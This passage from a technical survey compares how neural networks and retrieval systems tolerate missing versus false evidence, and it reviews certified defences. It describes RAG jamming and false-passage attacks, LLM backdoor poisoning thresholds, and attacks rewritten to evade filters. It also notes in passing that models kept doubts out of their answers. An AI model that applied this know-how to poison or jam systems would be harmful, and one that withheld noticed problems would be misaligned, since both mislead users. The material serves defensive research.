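The tax study also recorded only final answers, so we can't tell whether the models missed the contradiction or noticed it and didn't mention it. Other models have expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their answers. If this is common, models fail partly because they don't report problems they notice, and not only because they don't check for them.

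### One cause or several?

The best explanation for how networks handle random blanking and adversarial patches in images combines training and geometry. Networks survive random blanking because photographs contain redundant evidence and training can teach a network to use whatever remains. They fail under adversarial patches because a search can find harmful directions in input space that random damage almost never follows, and attention amplifies the effect in some transformers. Misleading backgrounds cause errors because networks learn to rely on backgrounds, a habit that training on random backgrounds nearly removes.

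For text, competition between memory and context best explains the errors caused by false documents. Models' tendency to proceed with whatever usable input they have better explains why they keep calculating when the input contradicts itself. It also explains many of the cases where they overlook an omission. High-dimensional geometry has little to do with either unless an attacker is searching for the most damaging wording.

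Images and text share only the arithmetic of a weighted vote. That arithmetic applies to almost any system that combines evidence, so it isn't a cause specific to neural networks. It also can't explain abstention, which accounts for much of the contrast between absent and misleading evidence in text. The similar contrast in images therefore probably has a different cause.

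## What should a threat model say about removing, adding and replacing evidence?

A threat model describes the attacker that a system has to withstand. It should specify what the attacker can do, what they know, how many parts of the input or training data they can change (the attack budget), and what outcome they want. A system can withstand one attacker and fail against another with the same budget, so calling it "robust" means little unless all four are specified.

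### Two attackers and three goals

Xiang and colleagues assume a very powerful attacker, limited only in how many passages they can insert. The attacker can place up to $k'$ passages, at any rank, among the $k$ that a retrieval system reads. They also know everything about the system, including the defence, the model's weights and the user's question.

The attacker in *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) is more like an ordinary person with a grudge or something to hide, such as a restaurant owner who wants to stop bad reviews from influencing an AI-generated summary. The attacker can post one document and edit it repeatedly, but can't change anyone else's. They can see the system's replies, but don't know which language model it uses or how many documents it reads. They also know the exact wording of the question, which is realistic only when questions are predictable.

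Both kinds of attacker are useful in testing. A defence that works against the powerful one also works against weaker ones with the same budget. Failure against the restaurant owner is more worrying because many people could cause it.

The first attacker also wants a bad answer, such as Fuji, while the second wants a refusal, which is harder to expose because a user can't fact-check "I don't know". An attacker could also want an unnoticed omission, such as a summary that praises the restaurant's food but leaves out the food poisoning. The system then doesn't have to say anything false, as with the half-truths about news events.

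### What random deletions test

Suppose a system reads ten passages, of which three name Everest and seven are irrelevant. If we delete three passages at random, the chance of removing all three useful ones is 1 in 120. A system that needs just one useful passage would therefore pass this test more than 99% of the time, but an attacker who can choose which three to delete would make it fail every time.

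The random test is even less informative about the restaurant owner, who can't delete anything, because it never shows the model a false or disruptive document. It does measure reliability, such as how often the system will fail when some pages don't load.

Xiang and colleagues point out that even a test with a real attack can make a defence look better than it is if a better attack exists, and that stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned claims of robustness. Random deletion is a particularly weak attack, so its results are especially optimistic.

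### Adding a document can remove another

An attacker's operation can have different effects on different systems. Suppose five passages all name Everest and an attacker adds two that name Fuji. If the system reads all seven, Everest leads by 5 to 2. If it reads only five, the new passages replace two of the originals, and Everest leads by 3 to 2. In the second case, each addition reduces the lead by two votes, as a flipped bit does in the coding argument.

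An attacker who can only add passages can effectively remove evidence, even if the added passages are true. If five true passages about Himalayan climbing rank above the five that name Everest, the system never receives the answer. A system that checks whether its passages settle the question would then abstain. But a system that summarises restaurant reviews has no particular fact to check for, so it might not detect that the bad reviews are missing.

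Changing existing passages can do more harm than adding the same number of new ones. In the list of ten, suppose the three passages that name Everest rank highest. Adding two passages that name Fuji pushes out the two lowest-ranked passages, which are irrelevant, and Everest still leads by 3 to 2. If the attacker instead rewrites two of the Everest passages to name Fuji, Fuji leads by 2 to 1. Xiang and colleagues note that once malicious passages are at least as numerous as useful ones, even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone. A good system can therefore still answer correctly after the first attack, but not reliably after the second.

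### Documents that cause refusals

Shafran and colleagues call their attack jamming. They tested it on six open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of two collections. The systems read five documents, normally including the attacker's. A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not after it. Depending on the model and setup, one document jammed 28% to 73% of the questions.

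The attacker's document also displaces a true one, so the researchers checked whether that loss alone could explain the refusals. The table shows the share of answers that disappeared in a smaller test of up to 50 questions.

| Change to the five documents | Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true document fewer | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Document with random text added | 10% | 3% | 7% |
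| Jamming document added | 66% | 39% | 47% |

The missing document and the meaningless text each account for only a small part of the harm. Most of it comes from content the attacker has tuned against the system.

The instructions probably made abstentions more likely, because they told the models to use only the documents and to reply "I don't know" if these weren't enough. Here that reply was usually a mistake, because the four remaining documents were nearly always enough when the model read them alone. A test that treats every abstention as safe would count a successful jamming attack as good behaviour.

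Adding two or three jamming documents worked less well than adding one. For Llama-2-7b, the success rate fell from 66% with one document to 44% with two and 46% with three. A larger budget still can't make an attacker weaker, because an attacker who may add three documents can choose to add only one. The researchers had tuned each document separately, and the documents may have interfered with one another. A defender who tested only the three-document version would have underestimated the danger, a mistake Xiang and colleagues warn about.

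Larger models were harder to jam, at least when the attacker hadn't tuned the document against them. Documents made for the small models jammed at most 13% of questions on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Shafran and colleagues tuned documents against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the documents jammed three, one and three out of ten questions, respectively. These models are from 2024, and ten questions are too few for a reliable rate. The jamming documents also looked so unnatural that a simple filter could separate nearly all of them from ordinary text. A threat model should therefore specify whether the attacker's documents must look like ordinary text.

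### Removing most of the training data

An attacker can also target a network's training examples, but networks can tolerate losing many of these too. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, removed about 90% of their training images of handwritten digits and about 40% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a negligible loss of accuracy. At those levels, the two methods they tested for choosing which images to remove beat random removal by only about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by less on the digits.

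ImageNet is harder to shrink, but *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports that one method can remove 25% of it, and another up to 35%, without reducing accuracy. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) argued that choosing examples well could make errors fall faster than usual as the data grow. The choice of examples also matters for DNA models, where *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) found that removing sequences the model already predicts well keeps most of the benefit of training.

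In all these experiments, whoever chooses the deletions is trying to keep the network accurate. An attacker would choose differently, for example by deleting every photograph of one category. ImageNet has 1,000 categories of roughly similar size, so this would remove only about 0.1% of the data. The network could then never learn to name that category, but most tests would miss this because average accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

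Pruning can also make false examples more harmful. Freese and Theunissen tested two methods that keep the examples that are hardest for a network to learn. When they gave many images wrong labels, those images were among the hardest, so the methods kept them and discarded correctly labelled ones, and accuracy collapsed. Discarding the hardest examples first removed the mislabelled images early and initially improved accuracy.

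### Replacing most of every image with noise

Networks can even learn from images that are mostly noise. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on three sets of simple greyscale images, such as digits and items of clothing. They gave each pixel in the training images an 80% chance of being replaced with random noise but left the labels correct. The networks still classified about 70% or more of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

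This happens because independent noise averages out. Suppose black is 0, white is 1 and the noise is equally likely to take any value between them. With 80% noise, a pixel that is always white in one class averages $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ over many training images, and one that is always black averages 0.4. Over 5,000 images, chance typically moves these averages by only about 0.005. The average image of the class is therefore a faded version of the clean average, even though nobody could recognise most of the individual pictures.

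Tahmassebpur and colleagues prove that under heavy noise, very wide networks approximately follow a rule that assigns each new image to the class whose average it most resembles. The small networks' accuracy closely matched the rule's when noise replaced about 90% of the pixels.

An attacker with the same budget would choose something more damaging than independent noise, such as replacing 80% of the pixels in every picture of a shirt with the matching pixels from one picture of a boot. The average of these pictures would be 20% shirt and 80% boot, and more training images wouldn't help.

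### A few hundred poisoned documents

An attacker who chooses the damage can succeed by corrupting a tiny share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. The model was intended to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

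At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. When models were later fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

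Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the researchers measured it before the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

Later results show that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoning could make an AI agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger, and measured success after the full course of further training. With 250 documents, the attack never worked on models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the training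 data, the figure was 20% in a comparable run and averaged 93% with a different kind of trigger.

The number of documents didn't reliably predict whether the attack succeeded either. With 50,000 documents and the same kind of trigger, the attack worked on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs at the higher dose differed by a factor of five, so chance may explain much of this variation. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found in a separate set of 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor formed, and that none formed with fewer than 750.

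### Why a budget needs a number and a share

Random damage is usually most naturally measured as a share of the data. If noise replaces 80% of each image, the remaining 20% still contributes to the average, and more images make the average more precise. When an attacker chooses the damage, extra clean data help only if they bear on the attacker's target. Ordinary text probably almost never contains the trigger phrase from Souly and colleagues' study, so the 250 poisoned documents would be a tiny share of all the training text but nearly all of the text that shows what follows the trigger. This would explain why adding more clean text made so little difference, although the study doesn't test this directly.

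It also suggests that false claims on well-covered subjects should be harder to plant, since many true documents would contradict them. A fixed number of pages naming Fuji as the highest mountain would be far outnumbered by pages naming Everest.

The same distinction applies to retrieval. Lewis and colleagues' database held 21 million passages. Five false passages would be about 0.00002% of it, but if the search ranked them highest, they would fill the whole list that the model reads. A defender who states the attacker's budget only as a share of the database would think this attack negligible.

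A threat model should also state the share of evidence that is false, as well as the number of false items, because a false passage has less effect when there are more true ones alongside it. When Shafran and colleagues increased the number of documents the system read from three to ten, the success rate of a single jamming document fell from 72% to 26% for Vicuna-7b, though only from 60% to 51% for Llama-2-7b. The share also affects whether a backdoor stays hidden. In Pallakonda and colleagues' runs, models with more poisoned than clean examples usually misbehaved even without the trigger, which makes them easier to catch.

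The attacker's budget also needs a unit, because a limit on the number of documents may not limit the amount of text. Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the training data could make that page longer.

What an attacker attempts can differ greatly from what reaches the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on web pages that developers later collect as training data. It estimated that 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so the attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training data. But that estimate includes the 97% of pages where the researchers found no comment section. On pages that had one, about 4% of comments survived collection and filtering, so an attacker who targeted only those pages would need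 about 6,300 attempts.

Whether an attack survives also depends on its content. Some developers have a language model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one in the 250-document study, but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions.

### A test matrix for one retrieval system

The table applies these distinctions to the system that reads ten passages. At the start, the three highest-ranked passages name Everest and the other seven are irrelevant. The prompt restricts the model to answering from the passages. The last two columns give the correct behaviour when tolerance is measured by answer preservation and by abstention.

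| Operation | Who chooses the damage | Budget | Should the answer stay "Everest"? | Should the system abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Chance | 3 passages | Yes, unless all three Everest passages go | Only in that case |
| Remove | Attacker who wants a refusal | The 3 Everest passages | No | Yes |
| Add | Chance | 2 irrelevant passages | Yes | No |
| Add | Attacker who wants a wrong answer | 2 passages naming Fuji | Yes, by 3 to 2 | Acceptable if it reports the conflict |
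| Add | Attacker who wants a refusal | 1 jamming document | Yes | No |
| Add | Attacker who wants an unnoticed gap | 10 true passages on other subjects | No | Yes |
| Replace | Chance | 1 passage, which now names Fuji | Yes | Acceptable if it reports the conflict |
| Replace | Attacker who wants a wrong answer | 2 Everest passages, which now name Fuji | No | Yes, and it should report the conflict |

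A real test should replace Everest with something less familiar. It should also repeat each row with larger budgets and with lists of different lengths, to separate the effect of the number of bad passages from the effect of their share. The tester should report the average over many trials for random damage, but for an attacker should report the most damaging attack found within the budget, even if it uses only part of the budget.

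## How can tolerance of missing parts be turned into a guarantee against false ones?

Testers can report only the most damaging attack they find, and someone may later find a worse one. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. They make many predictions, each from part of the input, so a false part can affect only some of them. They then combine the predictions by a rule that limits the influence of each. The proof holds whatever the false part contains, because predictions made without it don't change.

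Such a defence is useful only if the model tolerates missing evidence well enough to usually answer correctly from part of the input. Researchers usually measure the defence by certified accuracy, the share of test cases in which the system answers correctly and is proven to do so under any attack within the budget.

### Voting on strips of an image

Derandomised smoothing, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, classifies many copies of a picture, each with everything hidden except a small part, such as a narrow vertical strip. The system outputs the class predicted for the most copies. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) classified the copies with vision transformers instead of convolutional networks.

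Their images are 224 pixels wide. A strip can start at any column and wraps around the edge, so there are 224 views. Suppose each strip is $b$ pixels wide and the attacker alters a square $m$ pixels wide. A strip touches the square if it starts at any of the square's $m$ columns or at any of the $b-1$ columns before them. The attacker can therefore affect at most

$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

views. With strips of 19 pixels and a 32-pixel square, which covers 2% of the image, that is 50 views. The other 174 contain nothing the attacker has touched.

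In the worst case, all 50 affected views had voted for the leading class and now vote for the runner-up. The leader loses 50 votes and the runner-up gains 50. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their original totals, no patch of that size can change the result when

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2\Delta = 100 .$$

If the affected views could only abstain, the leader would lose up to 50 votes but the runner-up would gain none, so a lead of more than 50 would be enough. That is half the lead needed if they could switch votes, the same factor of two as in the coding argument. Suppose 140 views vote for "dog", 60 for "wolf" and 24 for other classes. The lead of 80 is safe if 50 views abstain, but a false patch could switch 50 votes from "dog" to "wolf", and "wolf" would then win by 110 to 90.

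Each view is a strip showing only about 8% of the picture, so the network has to recognise objects from very little. Salman and colleagues trained their networks on these strips and tested them on ImageNet.

| Network voting on 19-pixel strips | Accuracy on intact images | Certified accuracy, patches covering 2% |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S, a transformer of similar size | 63.5% | 31.6% |
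| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B, a transformer of similar size | 69.3% | 38.3% |

The transformers did better because they classified the strips more accurately. The ranking was the opposite in Gu and colleagues' experiments, where one adversarial patch fooled a transformer more often than a ResNet-50 of similar size. A patch can't draw attention away from the rest of the picture in strips that don't contain it.

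The defence still lowered ViT-B's accuracy on intact images from 81.8%, when it saw the whole picture, to 69.3%. Widening the strips to 37 pixels raised this to 73.2%. A patch can then appear in 68 views, so the required lead rises to 136, but the votes were also more accurate, and certified accuracy hardly changed (38.2%).

Transformers also run this defence faster, because they can drop the hidden patches instead of processing them as black squares. Salman and colleagues' ViT-B took 31.5 seconds to classify 1,024 images by voting, while the smaller ResNet-50 took 149.5 seconds. Without the defence, ViT-B needed about one second.

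The guarantee covers any change confined to 32 adjacent columns, but not the same amount of change spread across the image. A vertical bar 2 pixels wide touches 20 views, so a dozen well-spaced bars of the size Gupta and colleagues used could touch all 224 views while covering about 1% of the image.

### Covering the patch

Newer defences instead keep most of the picture and hide a small part. They make many copies of the picture, each with a mask in a different position. The positions are chosen so that at least one mask completely covers the attacker's patch, wherever it is. In that copy, the false part is now missing. The difficulty is identifying which copy that is.

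*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) uses such masks to detect attacks. The system hides one region of the image at a time from a vision transformer and warns the user if the transformer's answers differ. Suppose the transformer classifies an image correctly under every mask before an attack. If an adversarial patch then changes its answer, the transformer still classifies the image correctly when a mask covers the patch, and the disagreement triggers a warning.

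On ImageNet, this guarantee held for 67.1% of images against patches covering 2% of the picture, and the transformer classified 81.8% of intact images correctly. The difference implies that about 15% of intact images would be classified correctly but still set off a false alarm. An attacker can also trigger warnings deliberately to force the system to refuse, so detection only prevents wrong answers from going unnoticed. A newer detector in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) raised the certified share to 70.1% with a vision transformer and 73.6% with a ResNet.

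To recover the right answer instead of only raising a warning, the network has to tolerate two masked regions at once. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, looks for a mask under which the answer stays the same wherever a second mask goes. Suppose the network classifies an intact image correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. The mask that hides the patch passes the test, because the answer stays correct under every second mask. A mask that leaves the patch visible can't pass with a wrong answer, because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct answer.

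The same two-to-one rule holds for codes, where correcting one false symbol takes as much redundancy as filling in two missing ones.

The table combines figures from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). All are for vision transformers on ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Approach | Accuracy on intact images | Certified accuracy |
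|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT-B | Votes on strips | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| VOT-CrossCert | Votes on small views | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE | Masks | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser | Masks | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with MSGreedyCutout training | Masks | 82.4% | 64.9% |

Masking now performs much better than voting, mainly because a network is right more often when given nearly the whole image than when given only a strip of it.

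Lyu and colleagues report an even higher certified accuracy of 75.5% for their own defence, CertMask, which uses only one mask at a time. Its published rule doesn't seem to guarantee this accuracy. The masks overlap so that exactly six of them hide any patch. If the predictions for the masked copies of an image differ, the defence returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the most common class if there is none. By the researchers' formula, a 32-pixel patch requires 1,176 masks, so the patch remains at least partly visible in 1,170 copies. If the six copies that hide the patch give the right class and just one other copy does too, that class appears seven times, and a wrong class can win by 1,169 to 7.

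No other rule could close this gap by relying only on the network's tolerance of single masks. Suppose a picture of a dog and a picture of a wolf differ in only two small regions. Copying one region of the wolf picture into the dog picture gives the same image as copying the other region of the dog picture into the wolf picture. Any defence given this image must be wrong about one of the originals, even if the network classifies both correctly with either region hidden.

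Training on masked images can matter more than the choice of defence. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic signs with two ordinarily trained networks. After the networks had trained on masked signs, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, and accuracy on intact signs fell by at most 2.4 points. With ordinary training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy under a real attack, because the networks misread the masked copies. The test needed 666 predictions per sign, and the researchers trained each network only once.

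All these percentages describe clean test images with known labels, but a new photograph that a user receives may already have a patch added to it. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the usual masking test would have certified the original image, it can never certify a version in which a patch has changed the network's answer. Hiding the patch restores the original answer, so the answers don't agree.

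Zhou and colleagues' method, MRCert, can certify some images that already contain a patch by using up to four masks at once. It has to allow for a second patch as well, and guarding against two false regions requires tolerating four gaps. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs. Among those the network misclassified, MRCert returned the correct answer with a certificate for 35.1% when the patches were 16 pixels wide and for 24.8% when they were 32. PatchCURE certified none, although it recovered many correct answers.

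### Separate answers from separate passages

RobustRAG, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, applies the same principle to retrieved text. An ordinary system puts all ten passages into one prompt, where a single false passage can influence the whole answer. RobustRAG asks the language model the same question ten times, with a different passage each time, and tells it to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A false passage can then corrupt only one of the ten replies.

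For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Free text is harder to combine, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each reply, counts each keyword at most once per reply and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords without seeing any passages.

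Suppose six replies name Everest, one of them also mentions Nepal, three say "I don't know", and the attacker's passage produces the reply "Fuji". When seven replies give an answer, the default settings keep only keywords that appear at least twice, so they keep Everest and drop Nepal and Fuji.

The attacker could instead have mentioned Nepal a second time in the false passage, which would have kept that word in. To certify the answer, Xiang and colleagues therefore run the last step both with and without "Nepal" and check that the model is right each time. When several words are borderline, they try every combination, and if there are too many combinations to try, they count the question as uncertified.

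The other version combines the replies as the model writes them. At each step, the model predicts the next token separately from each passage, and the system adds up each token's probabilities. A passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so if the best token leads by more than 1 among the honest passages, one false passage can't change the choice. For longer answers, the system requires a larger lead. When no token has one, the system uses the token the model would write without any passages, which a false passage can't influence directly.

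A lead of 1 per false passage is consistent with the two-to-one rule because Xiang and colleagues calculate the lead from the nine honest passages that remain after the false one has pushed out the lowest-ranked passage. They have already counted the loss of that passage, so the total change in the original vote can still be two.

The RobustRAG evaluation used 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current news, and let the attacker control one of ten retrieved passages. With Mistral-7B and keyword counting, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and was certified to answer 38% correctly under any such attack. The ordinary system answered 69% correctly without an attack and had no certified answers. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, RobustRAG answered 81% correctly without an attack and was certified for 71%. Much of the gap between 71% and 38% on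 the original questions therefore probably comes from the difficulty of combining free text.

RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% in the worst cases to about 10%. With Llama-2-7B on RealtimeQA, planted instructions succeeded 97% of the time against the ordinary system and 12% of the time against keyword counting. Mistral-7B with keyword counting kept 72% accuracy under both attacks tested, and its certified accuracy was 38%, so its accuracy under the worst possible attack must lie between the two. Certified accuracy falls as the attacker controls more passages, and reaches zero when five of the ten are false.

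Isolating passages can lower accuracy when no single passage contains the answer. In tests by Quan, Gao and colleagues (*RAGSentinel*, 2026), Mistral-7B answered 73% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval and 57% with RobustRAG on HotpotQA, where many questions require facts from two documents. On MS-MARCO, where one passage is more often enough, RobustRAG did slightly better than ordinary retrieval (87% against 82%). Reading the passages in groups of two or three can help the model, but it leaves fewer groups to outvote one that contains a false passage.

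### Conditional proofs and measured resistance

RAGSentinel, Quan and colleagues' own defence from August 2026, tries to remove false passages before the language model reads them. A separate network turns the question into a vector, first alone and then together with each passage. The change in the vector roughly measures what each passage contributes. The system subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of the resulting vectors, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them all. A minority of outliers can't move this point very far. RAGSentinel keeps at most half the passages, favouring those that agree best with this centre and with one another.

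Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every false passage if three main conditions hold by a sufficient margin. Fewer than half of the passages must be false, the honest passages must produce similar changes in vectors inside a network, and the false ones must produce clearly different changes. RobustRAG's guarantee requires only a limit on the number of false passages. A defender can't check RAGSentinel's extra conditions without already knowing which passages are false. RAGSentinel's theorem also guarantees only that no false passages remain, not that the answer is correct.

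In tests of RAGSentinel, attacks with one false passage among ten succeeded at most 11% of the time, usually less often than against RobustRAG. However, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy without an attack was 7 to 15 percentage points lower than with ordinary retrieval, perhaps because RAGSentinel discards so many honest passages. With four false passages among the ten, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Four is still a minority, so the conditions on the vectors must often have failed.

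*PRA-RAG* (2026) offers another kind of guarantee, an upper limit on how far false passages can shift the meaning of the combined text. Such a limit is useful for comparing systems, but even a small shift in meaning might change a date or a dose.

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for cases in which every passage from the first search may be false, but it does not prove a guarantee. The model gives a separate answer from each passage that passes an initial filter. For each answer, the system writes a new query and searches again, excluding the passages it has already used. The model then removes unsupported claims from the new passages and combines the rest with its stored knowledge about the question.

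The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 100 questions when the system retrieved five passages. The attacker added up to five false documents per question, using a mix of three methods to make them.

| System | No false documents | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 79% | 61% | 47% | 30% |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 50% | 39% | 29% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 84% | 85% | 77% |

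RobustRAG's guarantee can't hold when false passages outnumber useful ones, so its collapse here is consistent with the guarantee. ShieldRAG did much better, but with five false documents it was still slightly less accurate than the model with no documents, which answered 81% of these questions correctly. With five false documents, ShieldRAG scored 57% on HotpotQA, against 56% without searching, and 80% on MS-MARCO, against 82%. Its advantage is that searching gained it 6 to 8 points when none of the documents were false and lost it few or none when five were. It might lose more on subjects the model knows little about.

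Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the filter worked and rewrote the false documents to pass it. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate rose from 20% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. This attacker didn't use the system's final answers as feedback or coordinate false documents across the second round of searches. Either could strengthen the attack, and without a proof there is no known limit on by how much.

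### Splitting the training data

Deep Partition Aggregation extends the principle to poisoned training data. It divides the training examples into separate groups, trains one model on each group and lets the models vote. A poisoned example goes into only one group, so it can corrupt only one vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) emphasises that this works without assuming that the original data are clean.

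Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a single language model. If 1,000 models were trained on separate shares of the data and voted on each answer, 250 added documents could corrupt at most 250 of them, so a lead of more than 500 votes would be safe. But each model would learn from only about a thousandth of the data, so the method suits tasks networks can learn from few examples.

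For generated text, a guarantee that no word will change is stricter than most users need, because many changes are harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* therefore also certifies that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on a dose in grams, with 55 choosing 2.2, 40 choosing 2.4 and 5 choosing 22. An attacker needs to corrupt only 8 models to change the answer to 2.4, but 29 to change it to 22. If the attacker can add at most 20 poisoned examples, the vote rules out the tenfold overdose but not the smaller error.

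## When does redundancy fail, and what can be added to it?

Splitting the training data among several models protects their vote only because each poisoned example reaches a single model. Redundancy always depends on a similar assumption, that one fault doesn't also damage the backups.

### Silent machines and lying machines

Engineers add spare machines to important computer systems, and the number they need depends on how the machines fail. Let $f$ be the largest number of failures that the system must survive.

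| What the failed machines do | Machines needed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Go silent | $f + 1$ | The system can tell which machines have stopped |
| Give false answers | $2f + 1$ | A trusted program collects the answers and takes a majority vote |
| Give different answers to different machines | $3f + 1$ | The machines must agree by exchanging unsigned messages |

Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, explains the two smaller counts. If $f$ of $f + 1$ machines stop responding, the last one still gives the correct answer. If machines can give false answers, $f + 1$ correct answers are needed to outvote $f$ false ones. Both counts assume that each failure affects only one machine.

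The largest count comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which represents the machines as generals agreeing on a plan by messenger. With three generals, one of them a traitor, a loyal lieutenant may receive an order to attack while the other lieutenant reports that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the messages look the same in both cases. A fourth general supplies a third version of the order, so the loyal lieutenants can follow the majority. If nobody can forge a signed message, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. Lamport and colleagues also assume that a general can tell when a message hasn't arrived, and they set "retreat" as the default order in that case.

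In a retrieval system, one trusted program usually counts the answers, so the $2f + 1$ requirement applies. AI agents that have to reach agreement by messaging one another may need $3f + 1$.

A backup sized for outages therefore doesn't protect against deception. Suppose a service runs on two servers to survive the loss of either. If one returns "Fuji" and the other "Everest", there is no majority. If the service uses whichever reply arrives first, the second server makes deception easier, because an attacker has two machines to choose from. Two servers protect against one false reply only if the service may refuse to answer when they disagree.

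### Five copies of one original

If five independent sources are each right 80% of the time, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time. But if all five copy one original, they always agree, so the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

The five copies still protect against loss, because we can delete any four without changing the answer. They would therefore pass a random-deletion test. But if the original is false, all five are false, and a majority vote can't correct the error.

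Most real sources are neither copies nor fully independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ voters are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together. At a correlation of 0.3, five voters are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and adding more voters can't raise that number above 3.3.

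### Programs written separately

One way to seek independence is to have different people write the same program separately and let the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities worked from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version ran on the same million random tests.

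The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which isn't always true at limited precision.

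Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, not that it is useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many programs had the same geometrical error, calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

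Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two working programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times. If about 31% of the groups failed that often and the rest never failed, the average would be 131. So voting seems to have removed the errors unique to one program and left the shared ones.

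Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming failures are independent in software that must almost never fail, because joint failures may be too rare to appear in any practical number of tests.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Different language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would agree 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

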